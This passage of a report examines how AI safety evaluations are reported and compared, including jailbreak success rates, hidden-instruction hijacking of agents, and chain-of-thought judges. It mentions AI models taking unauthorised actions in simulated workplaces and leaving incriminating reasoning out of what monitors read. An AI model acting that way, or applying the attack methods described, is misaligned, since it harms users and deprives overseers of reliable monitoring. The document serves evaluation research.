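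Fortune also wrongly described the 50 prompts as common jailbreaks. They were harmful requests, and the algorithm supplied the jailbreaks. An algorithm can try many versions of a request, so a 100% success rate for such an attack doesn't mean that the model will answer any harmful request a person types.

Cisco's random sampling is a strength because it supports conclusions about all 400 HarmBench prompts. DeepSeek R1 could have resisted the attack on as many as 21 of them and still had a 5% chance of failing on all 50 in the sample. Testing o1-preview on the full set would have narrowed its interval to about 22% to 31% if its rate had stayed at 26%.

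Testing more prompts would not have shown how the models handle longer conversations. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a later Cisco study, paired single-message attacks with attacks spread over several turns. The combined results ranked the models differently from either kind of attack alone, so a ranking that is statistically secure for one kind of attack can still be wrong for another. Conley and Chang argue that a single-message success rate may not be a sufficient basis for security decisions.

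### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, attempts at self-preservation and willingness to help people do harm. Anthropic also tested whether the models could undermine safety evaluations and human oversight. OpenAI (2025) ran its own safety and misalignment tests on Anthropic's models.

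Anthropic and OpenAI used different tests, so readers can't compare Anthropic's score for an OpenAI model with OpenAI's score for an Anthropic model. It is safer to compare models that the same team tested in the same way.

Bowman and colleagues say in the same sentence as their main finding about OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini that the settings were simulated and that some safeguards outside the models were off. This placement is good because a reader who copies the finding will probably copy the conditions too. Under these conditions, the results describe the underlying models, while someone using ChatGPT gets the model together with its safeguards.

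OpenAI noted in its post that it had launched GPT-5 since the tests, and it reported substantial improvements in areas such as sycophancy. The published results therefore did not cover OpenAI's newest model, and a table that used them would need the test dates as well as the model names.

In-house tests can also favour the company that wrote them, because it may have trained its models to avoid the behaviour that the tests measure. Companies can check for this by running their tests on each other's models. If each company's models do better on that company's own tests, the tests are probably part of the reason.

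### Comparisons in system cards

OpenAI's system cards mostly compare a new model with the company's earlier ones. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied the model's release in September, compares it mainly with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This table covers two comparisons from the GPT-5 card and three from the Astra card. "Not stated" means the test's description doesn't mention the item.

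| Test | Size | Interval | Compared with | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5: deception | Not stated | Not stated | o3 | Three scores where lower is better, one where higher is |
| GPT-5: planning violent attacks | 25 testers | 95% | o3 | Testers did not know which model was which |
| Astra: fixed jailbreak prompts | Not stated | 95% | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Prompts designed to defeat earlier models |
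| Astra: hidden instructions | 1,810 attacks, up to 15 tries | Not stated | GPT-5.6 Sol | Safeguards on for Astra, not stated for Sol |
| Astra: unwanted actions at work | Not stated | Not stated | Three GPT-5.6 models | With and without a confirmation policy |

A published interval can understate the uncertainty in a comparison. In the test on planning violent attacks, 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and policing compared answers from GPT-5 and o3. They judged GPT-5 safer 65.1% of the time, with a 95% interval of 63.7% to 66.5%. An interval this narrow corresponds to about 4,450 independent ratings, or roughly 180 per person, but ratings from the same person are unlikely to be independent. If those ratings had a correlation of only 0.05, the margin of error would grow from 1.4 to about 4.4 percentage points. GPT-5 would still be ahead, but the size of its lead would be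 less certain.

OpenAI calls the difference between GPT-5's 65.1% and o3's 34.9% a large effect, citing a value of 0.61 for Cohen's h, a measure of the distance between two proportions. By the usual convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The two percentages also come from the same result and sum to 100%, so each determines the other. Comparing 65.1% with an even split gives an h of 0.31.

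#### Prompts chosen because earlier models failed

A bigger problem is that the fixed jailbreak test in the Astra card makes a new model look safer than earlier ones even if it isn't. OpenAI had AI attackers write the prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models, and it acknowledges that lower refusal rates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore expected.

Suppose two models each violate on 1,000 of 10,000 requests, and 500 of those requests are the same for both. A test built from the first model's failures would give it a violation rate of 100% and the second model 50%, although the two are equally safe. A confidence interval wouldn't reveal that the difference came from how the requests were chosen.

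Half of the jailbreak prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training. These prompts are useful for checking that Astra didn't just learn to recognise one attacker's style, but they don't remove the bias, because the attackers were targeting older models. The tests of everyday harmful requests have a similar weakness, because OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly.

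The same bias may affect a comparison in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, where Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests and GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a gap of that size would be statistically significant with as few as 50 prompts. But if the prompts were also written to defeat older models, part of the gap comes from how OpenAI chose them. A fairer test would use prompts chosen with a model outside the comparison, or prompts developed with equal effort against each model.

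#### Zeros, safeguards and tied results

OpenAI also tested how often its models took unwanted actions, such as unauthorised purchases, in simulated workplaces. It ran the test with and without a confirmation policy that tells the model when to ask for the user's approval. These are the overall rates:

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the policy | 19.7% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
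| With the policy | 7.2% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Sol's rate is more than five times Astra's without the policy, but less than three times with it. The policy is on by default, so the second row is more relevant to most users. In both rows, Terra's rate is the closest to Astra's. An unpaired test would need about 890 tasks per model to reliably detect the difference between Terra's 5.7% and Astra's 3.0%.

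Several of the more detailed rates for Astra are 0.0%, which could mean no failures in 300 tasks or none in 3,000. The upper bound on the true failure rate would be about 1% with 300 tasks and 0.1% with 3,000. For other tests in which Astra had no failures, OpenAI cautions that the results don't show the model will respect every restriction elsewhere. That caveat is right, but it would be more useful if OpenAI also gave the number of tests.

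In the test with hidden instructions, the security firm Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks and estimated how often at least one of 15 tries would succeed in a scenario. The rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. These rates are averages over scenarios, so their precision depends largely on the number of scenarios rather than the number of attacks. If there were 120 scenarios, for example, Astra's interval would be about 5% to 15%. OpenAI shows results for 1, 10 and 15 tries, so readers can choose the number that matches the attacker they're worried about.

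OpenAI reports that Astra generally improved on Sol in a test of harmful requests with images, and that its decline on hateful content "is not statistically significant". Elsewhere in the card, it states that Astra did as well as Sol or better on all safety evaluations. To support that claim for hateful content, OpenAI would need an interval that ruled out any decline large enough to matter.

#### Judging models by their reasoning

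In another comparison, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. On a matched set of tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags than Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. This looks like one of the strongest comparisons in the card, because the set is large and the tasks are the same for both models.

The flags are hard to compare because the judge reads the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. If the judge caught a hypothetical 80% of Sol's bad behaviour and 60% of Astra's, 53% fewer flags would correspond to 37% less bad behaviour. Astra may really show half as much bad behaviour as Sol, but we can't tell from the number of flags alone.

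#### Decimal places and direction

Some figures are more precise than any realistic test could justify. OpenAI estimates in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card that 99.9534% of the model's outputs will not violate its harassment policy. To be confident of the last digit, OpenAI would have to check about 7 billion outputs, even if every output were judged correctly. Checking about 700,000 would justify "99.95%". Most readers would probably find "about 5 violations in 10,000 outputs" clearer than either percentage.

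Large changes can also be hard to see when success rates are high. The Astra card reports that resistance to hidden instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. On a bar chart with an axis from 0% to 100%, the two bars would be almost the same height. As attack success rates, the figures are 3.77% and 0.21%, an 18-fold drop that is easy to see on an axis that starts at zero. Publishing failure rates therefore gives developers one less reason to start the axis above zero.

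#### Comparing one card with another

OpenAI warns in the Astra card that scores from its earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because its policies, judges and datasets change. The card therefore includes new comparison scores for the latest versions of older models. Someone who copies figures from several cards into one chart loses the benefit of these new scores. The warning applies even more strongly to cards from different companies, which share neither policies nor judges.

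Reasoning effort can differ between tests in a single card. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, safety tests use the lowest reasoning settings available to users, because most people use those, while capability tests use the highest. Both choices are reasonable, but a buyer might assume the two sets of results describe the model at the same setting, which they don't. The Astra card, by contrast, gives several safety results at maximum effort.

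In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports both how often the model responded harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refused benign ones. It also compares the model on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, with the same model used by developers without a system prompt. The claude.ai version handled harmful requests better.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. Fable has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A table needs to identify the exact product, because a row labelled only with the underlying model's name could refer to either.

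Corrections should also be easy to find. The Astra card opens with a dated list of changes, including one from 22 September that revises Astra's health scores because OpenAI had misconfigured the test. Anyone who copied the old scores can see they are out of date.

### Audits of published results

Outside groups have started to review how AI developers report results. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a research organisation, compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assessed the cards' transparency and whether outsiders could verify their claims, but did not test the models. Such a review can find a missing sample size but can't establish whether a reported score is right.

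The best-known count of statistical reporting covers academic papers. Arawjo puts the share that report any statistics at 16%, a figure that appears to come from a 2025 review of 445 benchmarks led from the Oxford Internet Institute. It doesn't measure how often developers publish intervals in launch charts and system cards. It also doesn't measure the quality of the statistics, since a paper that gave a perfect score an interval of zero width would still count.

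Other researchers are trying to collect scattered results in one place. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents an interface that shows different organisations' scores for the same model and benchmark side by side. Its page for GPT-5 lists each organisation's score, the range, and the mean with a 95% interval. It also counts how many results come from the developer and how many from third parties.

The individual scores are more useful than the mean. If one tester reports a violation rate of 2% and another reports 8%, the next step is to check whether their test conditions differed. The mean of 5% may not describe any test that anyone ran. Its confidence interval is also hard to interpret, because testers don't choose their conditions at random. With only two scores, the standard formula for small samples would give 5% plus or minus 38 percentage points.

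None of these records shows what readers understood. FlowingData and PC Gamer noticed that OpenAI's bars didn't match their labels, but FlowingData is a site about charts, so its reaction doesn't show whether ordinary viewers relied on the bars, the labels or neither. Fortune's article shows what a journalist reported about DeepSeek R1, but not whether readers concluded that its rivals were safe. Similarly, audits can show how many publishers leave out intervals, but not how many readers would have changed their minds if the intervals had been there.

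## Government comparisons and official reporting guidance

Comparisons published by government testers can have the same gaps as those published by developers, even though the testers have no model to sell. In the United States, CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones and drafts advice on how to run and report such comparisons, so readers can check its figures against its own recommendations.

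### "12 times more likely"

In September 2025, CAISI announced evaluation results for three DeepSeek models (R1, a later version called R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Both security findings are for R1-0528, which CAISI called DeepSeek's most secure model. Agents running on it were, on average, "12 times more likely" than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions designed to derail them from a user's task. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for US reference models.

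CAISI's announcement gave both rates for jailbreaking, which differ by 86 percentage points, but only a ratio for hijacking, so readers can't calculate that gap. A ratio of 12 could mean rates of 1.2% and 0.1%, or 96% and 8%. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the American average is at most 8.3% and the gap at most 92 points. A company deciding whether to let an agent read its email would probably care whether the agent obeys a malicious message once in 80 attempts or nearly every time.

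The words "on average" are also ambiguous. Suppose the DeepSeek model follows 20% of instructions to send phishing emails and 40% of instructions to download malware, and the American models follow 1% and 10%. The average of the two ratios (20 and 4) is 12, but the ratio of the average rates (30% and 5.5%) is about 5.5.

Some press reports gave absolute rates. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported rates for stealing two-factor login codes and for repeating misleading Chinese state narratives. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gave a rate for phishing emails and compared it only with the leading American model's. The table combines these second-hand figures with CAISI's own.

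| Test | DeepSeek model | DeepSeek rate | US rate | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking, all tasks | R1-0528 | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement | At most 92 points | 12 |
| Hijacking, login codes | R1 | 37% | 4% | 33 points | 9 |
| Hijacking, phishing emails | V3.1 | 48% | 0% | 48 points | Undefined |
| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 | 94% | 8% | 86 points | 12 |
| State narratives, in English | V3.1 | 5% | 2% to 3% | 2 to 3 points | 1.7 to 2.5 |
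| State narratives, in Chinese | V3.1 | 12% | 2% to 3% | 9 to 10 points | 4 to 6 |

The last two rows relate to a third ratio in the announcement, that DeepSeek models echoed "four times as many" inaccurate and misleading state narratives as American ones. Daily Security Review reports that there were 190 questions. If V3.1 answered each question once and scored 5% in English against 2% for a single American model, the 95% interval for the gap would be about −0.7 to 6.7 points. In Chinese, with scores of 12% and 3%, it would be about 4 to 14 points. So the gap could be noise in English but probably isn't in Chinese, and a single overall ratio doesn't show this.

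The announcement also gives no sample sizes or intervals for the security tests. Chance is not a serious explanation for the difference in jailbreaking rates, since even 9 successes in 10 against 1 in 10 would have a p-value of about 0.001. The ratio of the two rates is much less certain than the difference between them. If each rate came from 100 unrelated requests, the 95% interval would be 79 to 93 percentage points for the difference and 6 to 23 times for the ratio.

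### Several American models in one figure

An average of several models doesn't show a buyer how any one of them performed. A US rate of 8% could mean that all four models responded to 8% of requests, or that three responded to 2% and the fourth to 26%. Ticong reports that American models complied with 5% to 12% of jailbroken requests. If that is the range across models, they differed fairly little, but readers of the announcement had no way to know that.

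CAISI also didn't specify in its announcement which models each average includes. It compared R1-0528 with "frontier" models for hijacking and with "reference" models for jailbreaking, so the smaller models, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, may be in one average but not the other.

For the Chinese side, CAISI used the result from DeepSeek's most secure model instead of an average, which made its claim more cautious. But this compares one company's best result with the typical result of a mixed group. Listing each of the seven models in its own row would have avoided both problems and taken little more space.

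In news coverage, Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* and Daily Security Review both quoted the ratio "12 times more likely" without an absolute rate. Axios also quoted a congressman who hoped the report would build support for banning DeepSeek from government devices. Ticong left out the ratio and gave the absolute rates for login codes, 37% against 4%, so its readers could see how often the attack worked. Only experiments on readers can establish whether the ratio made the danger seem larger.

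### Criticism of the DeepSeek evaluation

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, a developer of uncensored AI models, called CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's models a political "hit piece". He accepts that these models are easier to jailbreak than heavily safety-trained American ones, but objects to how CAISI chose and framed the comparison.

The complaint about framing has some basis, because the announcement quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the report makes it clear "that American AI dominates". A government that wants its own industry to win has an interest in the result, as a developer does, although this doesn't make the measured rates wrong. Hartford also stresses that CAISI found no backdoors or spyware in DeepSeek's models, but the announcement doesn't claim that CAISI found any.

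Hartford's second complaint is that some of the tests were private, so outsiders can't reproduce them. Keeping tests private makes sense because developers can train a model on public questions and raise its score. But CAISI could still have published the number of requests and an interval for each rate without revealing the prompts.

Hartford raises a more serious objection. He argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, generally have fewer safety layers than proprietary ones, so the gap may reflect openness more than anything specific to DeepSeek. CAISI did test another open-weight model, gpt-oss, though Hartford says it didn't. He calls the larger version of gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but gives no measurements. The announcement has no separate rate for gpt-oss, which would have been the most useful number in the comparison, and doesn't list the models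 behind the 8% figure, so that figure can't show whether openness explains the gap.

Test conditions may also have contributed to the gap. Ticong writes that CAISI ran the models from downloaded weights, but this can only be true of the models with open weights. Users reach GPT-5 and Opus 4 through their developers' services, which may add filters that the downloaded DeepSeek models lacked.

CAISI addressed some of these complaints in its later evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026. It committed to a set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose them by their results. V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek had selected, but closer to a model released eight months earlier on CAISI's.

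### Choosing an attack on one set of data and scoring it on another

In July 2026, CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and compared it with other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a better way to compare models' resistance to hijacking than giving every model the same attack.

The agents worked in a simulated office with emails, calendars and documents. CAISI took 31 attack texts from public sources and used them to try to make each agent carry out four malicious tasks. It hid the attacks in an email, a calendar event or a document. For each model and each of the 12 combinations of task and hiding place, CAISI tried the attacks on a development set of scenarios and picked the most successful one. It then ran that attack on a separate test set and reported only the test set result.

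The separate test set removes the effect of lucky attacks. Suppose all 31 attacks really work 10% of the time and testers try each on 20 scenarios. By chance, the best one will appear to work about 26% of the time on average. Reporting that figure would overstate the model's weakness, and the error would be larger for a model tested on fewer scenarios or with more candidate attacks. On new scenarios, the same attack would work about 10% of the time.

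The method also makes the comparison fairer. If every model faced one fixed attack, the result would depend on which models that attack happened to work well against. Here each model faces whichever of the same 31 candidate attacks works best against it. The scores therefore measure comparable quantities, as Chouldechova and colleagues require, even though the attacks differ.

CAISI's first test measures only resistance to public attacks, which developers can study and train against. GLM-5.2 was never hijacked in that test, so the second test is more revealing. In it, an automated system developed new attacks for each model, one candidate at a time, using one malicious task and one place to hide the attack. CAISI ran the process five times and plotted the median success rate and the middle half of the results. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds than the other open-weight models but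 fewer than the proprietary American ones.

CAISI may not have taken the same precaution in its jailbreak test. It tested each model on 30 malicious cybersecurity requests, using the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for that model, but its description mentions no separate data for this selection. If CAISI chose and scored the jailbreaks on the same 30 requests, a model on which each jailbreak works 10% of the time would have a reported rate of about 22%. This would raise the reported rates of most models, but by different amounts, even though every model had the same number of requests and jailbreaks. For example, a model that no jailbreak affects would stay at zero.

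### Error bars that differ by a factor of two

The error bars in CAISI's hijacking chart for GLM-5.2 extend one standard error on each side, which makes them roughly 68% intervals. Two weeks later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by the British and American institutes, used 95% intervals, which are about 1.96 times as long for the same data. A reader comparing the two charts could mistake CAISI's shorter bars for a more precise measurement of GLM-5.2.

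The GLM-5.2 report also mixes 95% intervals, which it uses in charts of capability over time, with standard errors, which it uses in charts of single benchmarks. An appendix table gives scores such as 39.3 ± 2.9 without defining the ±. That score is the percentage of 285 cybersecurity challenges that GLM-5.2 solved. The usual formula gives a standard error of 2.9 points, so the ± must be a standard error. The 95% interval is 34% to 45%, but a reader who took ±2.9 for a 95% margin would get 36% to 42%.

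Standard-error bars can make differences look more certain than they are. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test, GPT-5.5 scored 95.5 ± 1.5 and GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 ± 2.0. The bars don't overlap, but the unpaired 95% interval for the gap is −0.8 to 9.0 points, which includes zero. CAISI prints the best score on each benchmark in bold, which makes GPT-5.5 look like a clear winner. On one mathematics test, the bold score is only 0.4 points above the next, with standard errors of 1.0 and 1.1.

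The table also gives an interval with no width, 100.0 ± 0.0, for GPT-5.5, which solved every problem in a set of 30. A Wilson interval for 30 out of 30 is 89% to 100%. GLM-5.2's hijacking rate of zero needs an upper bound for the same reason, but CAISI doesn't state how many scenarios were in the test set. With 300 unrelated scenarios, the upper bound on the true rate would be about 1%. If scenarios within each combination of task and hiding place were so similar that CAISI effectively had only 12 results, the bound would be 22%.

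Some of the published standard errors are probably too small. ExploitBench, a test of writing software exploits, covers 41 vulnerabilities and checks for 16 signs of progress on each. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 ± 0.9 in its own report but 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment, which doesn't explain the change. The 95% interval around the first score, 19.6 to 23.2, excludes the second. For all four models with an ExploitBench score, the ± matches the ordinary formula for about 1,970 independent results, the number of checks in three runs (3 × 41 × 16). But the 16 checks are steps towards the same exploit, so their results are closely related. A standard error that accounts for this, and treats the 41 vulnerabilities as a sample of similar ones, could be as high as 6 points. A change in the test setup could also explain the difference between the two reports.

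### What the official guidance asks for

CAISI's advice is in NIST AI 800-2, which NIST released as a draft in January 2026. It covers automated benchmarks and is mainly for technical staff who evaluate models, although NIST also asked for comments from people who read the results, such as procurement specialists. It leaves detailed statistical methods to other documents, including the NIST report by Keller and colleagues on mixed models.

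Researchers at Princeton described the draft's reporting practices in their response to it. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft asks evaluators to:

- analyse results statistically and quantify their uncertainty, including variation between a model's answers and variation from the choice of test items
- share details of the evaluation, consider reporting results for single items as well as totals, and, as an emerging practice, release transcripts
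- qualify their claims.

The draft also includes comparability as a principle for designing tests. It notes that a statistical analysis may leave out prompt format and other conditions that can shift a score.

The Princeton researchers supported these practices but wanted more attention to reliability. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They asked NIST to recommend running each task several times (they used five runs) and reporting the variation between runs for each task. They also wanted tests with reworded prompts.

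Their most useful suggestion for safety tables is to report the worst outcomes and the spread of severity, because an average counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as one failure each. A violation rate has the same limitation. Two models can each violate on 2% of prompts even if one gives mild insults and the other gives weapons instructions.

The comment period for AI 800-2 closed on 31 March 2026. NIST doesn't plan to publish the comments, so it is hard to know whether other respondents agreed. Guidance issued in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to which the United States belongs, still cites AI 800-2 as an initial public draft.

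#### The international guidance

The network's guidance builds on AI 800-2 and adds detail on preparing a test. The network advises evaluators to divide a benchmark into three parts: a few items for exploring how the model behaves, 70% to 80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20% to 30% for the final score. It calls failing to keep these parts separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes. CAISI's hijacking test follows the same principle.

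Splitting the prompts makes the final score less precise, which the network doesn't discuss. For a model with a 2% violation rate, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points on 400 prompts, but 1.3 to 1.6 points if only 80 to 120 prompts are left for the final score. The network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that a large benchmark can reserve a smaller share for tuning. When violation rates are low, evaluators should probably first decide how many prompts they need for the final score, then tune on the rest.

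The guidance also recommends power analysis, several trials per item, and checks of AI judges against human labels. It covers displaying uncertainty in only one sentence, in a list of common problems, which states that evaluators should report results with "appropriate uncertainty quantification, such as standard errors, confidence intervals, or credible intervals". Both of CAISI's kinds of error bar meet this standard, even though one is twice as long as the other. Requiring evaluators to label the bars, or recommending a single level such as 95%, would do more to help readers compare charts.

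The network's guidance leaves out much of what a safety comparison needs. It excludes attacks on safeguards, refusal tests, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also excludes the interpretation of results and gives no advice on ratios, rankings or chart design, so an evaluator could follow every recommendation and still publish "12 times more likely" without giving a rate.

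### CAISI's figures against its own advice

The table checks the 2025 DeepSeek announcement and the 2026 GLM-5.2 report against the two sets of advice. It shows what was missing from the announcement, which is the version journalists quoted. The announcement isn't a fair test of whether CAISI follows its own rules, because it predates both sets of advice and summarises a longer report.

| Advice | DeepSeek announcement | GLM-5.2 report |
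|---|---|---|
| Quantify uncertainty | No intervals | On most scores, but of two kinds, and undefined in one table |
| Explain the test conditions | Almost no settings | Settings, budgets and safeguards in an appendix |
| Use separate data for tuning | Not stated | Yes for hijacking, not stated for jailbreaks |
| Consider results for single items | Averages over several US models | One score per model, none for single items |
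| Release transcripts | None | None |
| Qualify claims | "Far more susceptible" | "Probably" and "appears potentially more robust" |

The GLM-5.2 report is better on most of these points. CAISI states that it tested the American models with their public safeguards and the open-weight models without added safeguards, because people would normally run the open-weight models that way. CAISI mentions the developers' safeguards in one chart's caption and gives the full account in an appendix, so a reader who sees only the other charts might attribute the whole difference in results to the models themselves.

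CAISI also qualifies its safety results in the report's summary, where it warns that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around the model's safeguards, however well the model resisted the tests. Later in the report, it describes its misuse results as a lower bound because they cover only prompt-based attacks.

Reporting of uncertainty has improved unevenly. The V4 Pro evaluation, which came two months before the GLM-5.2 report, gives 95% intervals for overall capability scores (800 ± 28 for V4 Pro and 749 ± 46 for GPT-5.4 mini) but not for individual benchmarks. CAISI calls the two overall scores similar, which is reasonable because the 95% interval for the difference, about −3 to 105, includes zero. An earlier NIST table of results for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking gives scores to one decimal place without intervals, and bolds the best score on each benchmark even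 when the lead is 0.4 points.

### Legal duties

None of this guidance is binding. NIST says adopting AI 800-2 is voluntary, and the network's document is only advice for evaluators. The European Commission's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a legal standard. Developers choose whether to sign it, but it is meant to help them comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

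According to the International Network, an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result is sound for the test as run, and external validity that it carries over to real conditions. These requirements give developers a reason to measure uncertainty, because they can't easily show that a result is reproducible without knowing how much it changes between runs. But having to measure uncertainty doesn't oblige a developer to publish it next to a score, so a developer could give regulators careful intervals and still leave them off the chart in its launch presentation.

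## Experiments on how people read charts, intervals and rankings

Correctly calculated intervals can still mislead readers who don't know what the bars on a chart stand for. Experiments test for this by showing people the same data in different formats. Some measure understanding by asking questions that have a right answer. Others measure belief, such as how large a difference seems, or choice, such as which hospital a person would pick. A format that improves one of these can leave the others unchanged.

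### No direct test on AI comparisons

No published experiment appears to have shown lay readers a table or chart of AI models' safety scores, or of their benchmark scores in general, and measured what they concluded. MLCommons foresaw the need for one. Ghosh and colleagues list risks to AILuminate, including that users may misunderstand the visual display of scores or not read disclaimers. To address the first risk, they propose testing the display on its intended users and revising it. They also mark as adopted a plan to show uncertainty estimates prominently with the results, but the wording that MLCommons requires in advertisements doesn't include an interval.

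In the closest work on AI rankings, *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, mostly doctoral students, about language model leaderboards. Five had known little or nothing about them, and one didn't know what the benchmark columns meant on first seeing them. Seven chose models mainly on recommendations from people they knew. The participants deeply distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide. Eight people from one university's network can't represent researchers in general, let alone buyers. Interviews also record what people say about rankings, which may differ from what they conclude when they see one.

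*Evaluation Cards* drew on interviews with 12 technical evaluators, engineers and policy staff, and its interface has separate views for researchers and other readers. Interviews like these can show which information people want, but not whether they would interpret it correctly.

Experiments with lay people have mostly concerned a single AI system. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, told participants how accurate a model was and measured how often they changed their predictions to match the model's. Participants' trust depended on both the stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies could make a stated accuracy easier to understand, but that people who understood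 it better didn't necessarily rely on the system more appropriately. Neither experiment had participants choose between models.

*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) describes an experiment on layout in which 235 people (105 ordinary individuals and 130 developers and compliance experts) received information about an AI system's risks and benefits as either a card or a report. On one of the study's measures, compliance experts scored the card 69 and the report 58. Participants liked the card's brevity, though some thought it too simple for complex decisions. These results mildly support short formats but don't show how people compare numbers.

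Everything else has to come from other fields, mainly medicine, psychology and the study of charts.

### What readers take error bars to mean

In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005) invited researchers who had published articles in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine to a website, and 473 responded. The respondents saw a figure showing two averages with error bars and adjusted it until the averages seemed just significantly different at the 0.05 level.

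The right answer depends on the kind of bar. Suppose the averages come from separate groups and have equal standard errors. When the difference between them is just significant, 95% intervals overlap by about three-fifths of one margin of error, and bars of one standard error have a clear gap between them. Many respondents didn't adequately distinguish the two kinds of bar. A reader who treats touching bars as the threshold for significance will be too strict with 95% intervals, where touching means a p-value of about 0.006, and too lenient with standard error bars, where it means about 0.16.

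Respondents also didn't recognize that it matters whether the two averages come from separate groups or from repeated measurements of the same group. On most safety benchmarks every model answers the same prompts, so readers can't tell from the models' individual error bars whether two models differ.

*How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) cites another study in which researchers and graduate students read a list of false statements about confidence intervals and, on average, accepted more than half of them. Lay readers are unlikely to do better.

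Part of the confusion comes from publishers, who use error bars to show different quantities. Hofman and colleagues cite a review of one journal's 2012 articles in which 49% of error bars showed standard errors, 42% showed the spread of the data, and 5% had no explanation. Only one showed a 95% confidence interval. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo finds that when AI developers include error bars, the bars are nearly always one standard error long and often lack a clear label. Anthropic, for instance, described some of its bars as coming from "bootstrap sampling within problems", so readers can't tell whether they are standard errors or intervals.

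Arawjo recommends drawing 95% intervals and labeling them. That would remove one source of error, but the experiment by Belia and colleagues shows that trained readers can misjudge 95% intervals too. Belia and colleagues didn't test whether a sentence such as "these two models are not clearly different" would have corrected the readers' mistakes.

### Bars and their alternatives

Bar charts also bias how people read averages. In *Bar graphs depicting averages are perceptually misinterpreted*, Newman and Scholl (2012) showed people a bar whose end marked an average and asked how likely a particular value was to belong to the underlying data. People judged values inside the bar more likely than values equally far from the average but outside it. The bias appeared with and without error bars, in bars that rose from the bottom of the chart and bars that hung from the top, and among students,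 other adults and online participants.

On a chart of violation rates, the bias Newman and Scholl found would incline readers to think the true rate lies below the end of the bar, making a model seem somewhat safer than its score. For low scores, the Wilson interval is skewed in the opposite direction, extending further above the score than below it. Newman and Scholl asked about individual data points, though, so applying their result to the true rate behind a score is an inference.

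*Biasing and debiasing health decisions with bar graphs* (Okan, Garcia-Retamero and Cokely, 2018) found in three experiments that the bias also affected judgements and decisions about medical treatment. People with better graph-reading skills showed more of it, so designing a chart for experts does not prevent it. Replacing the bars with dots made people's interpretations more accurate.

Another mistake is to take the end of the bar as the upper limit of the data. Medical Xpress (2022) describes a study by Kerns and Wilmer, who asked hundreds of people to draw dots on a bar chart of averages to show where they thought the underlying data lay. About one in five completely misinterpreted the chart. *The Paradox of Certainty*, a conference study, reports similar results. Its participants estimated averages least accurately from bars, and many took the middle of the bar for the average despite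 clear labels. However, Reimann's *Perception of means in bar charts* reports the bias found by Newman and Scholl but not the error found by Kerns and Wilmer, so the bias is better established.

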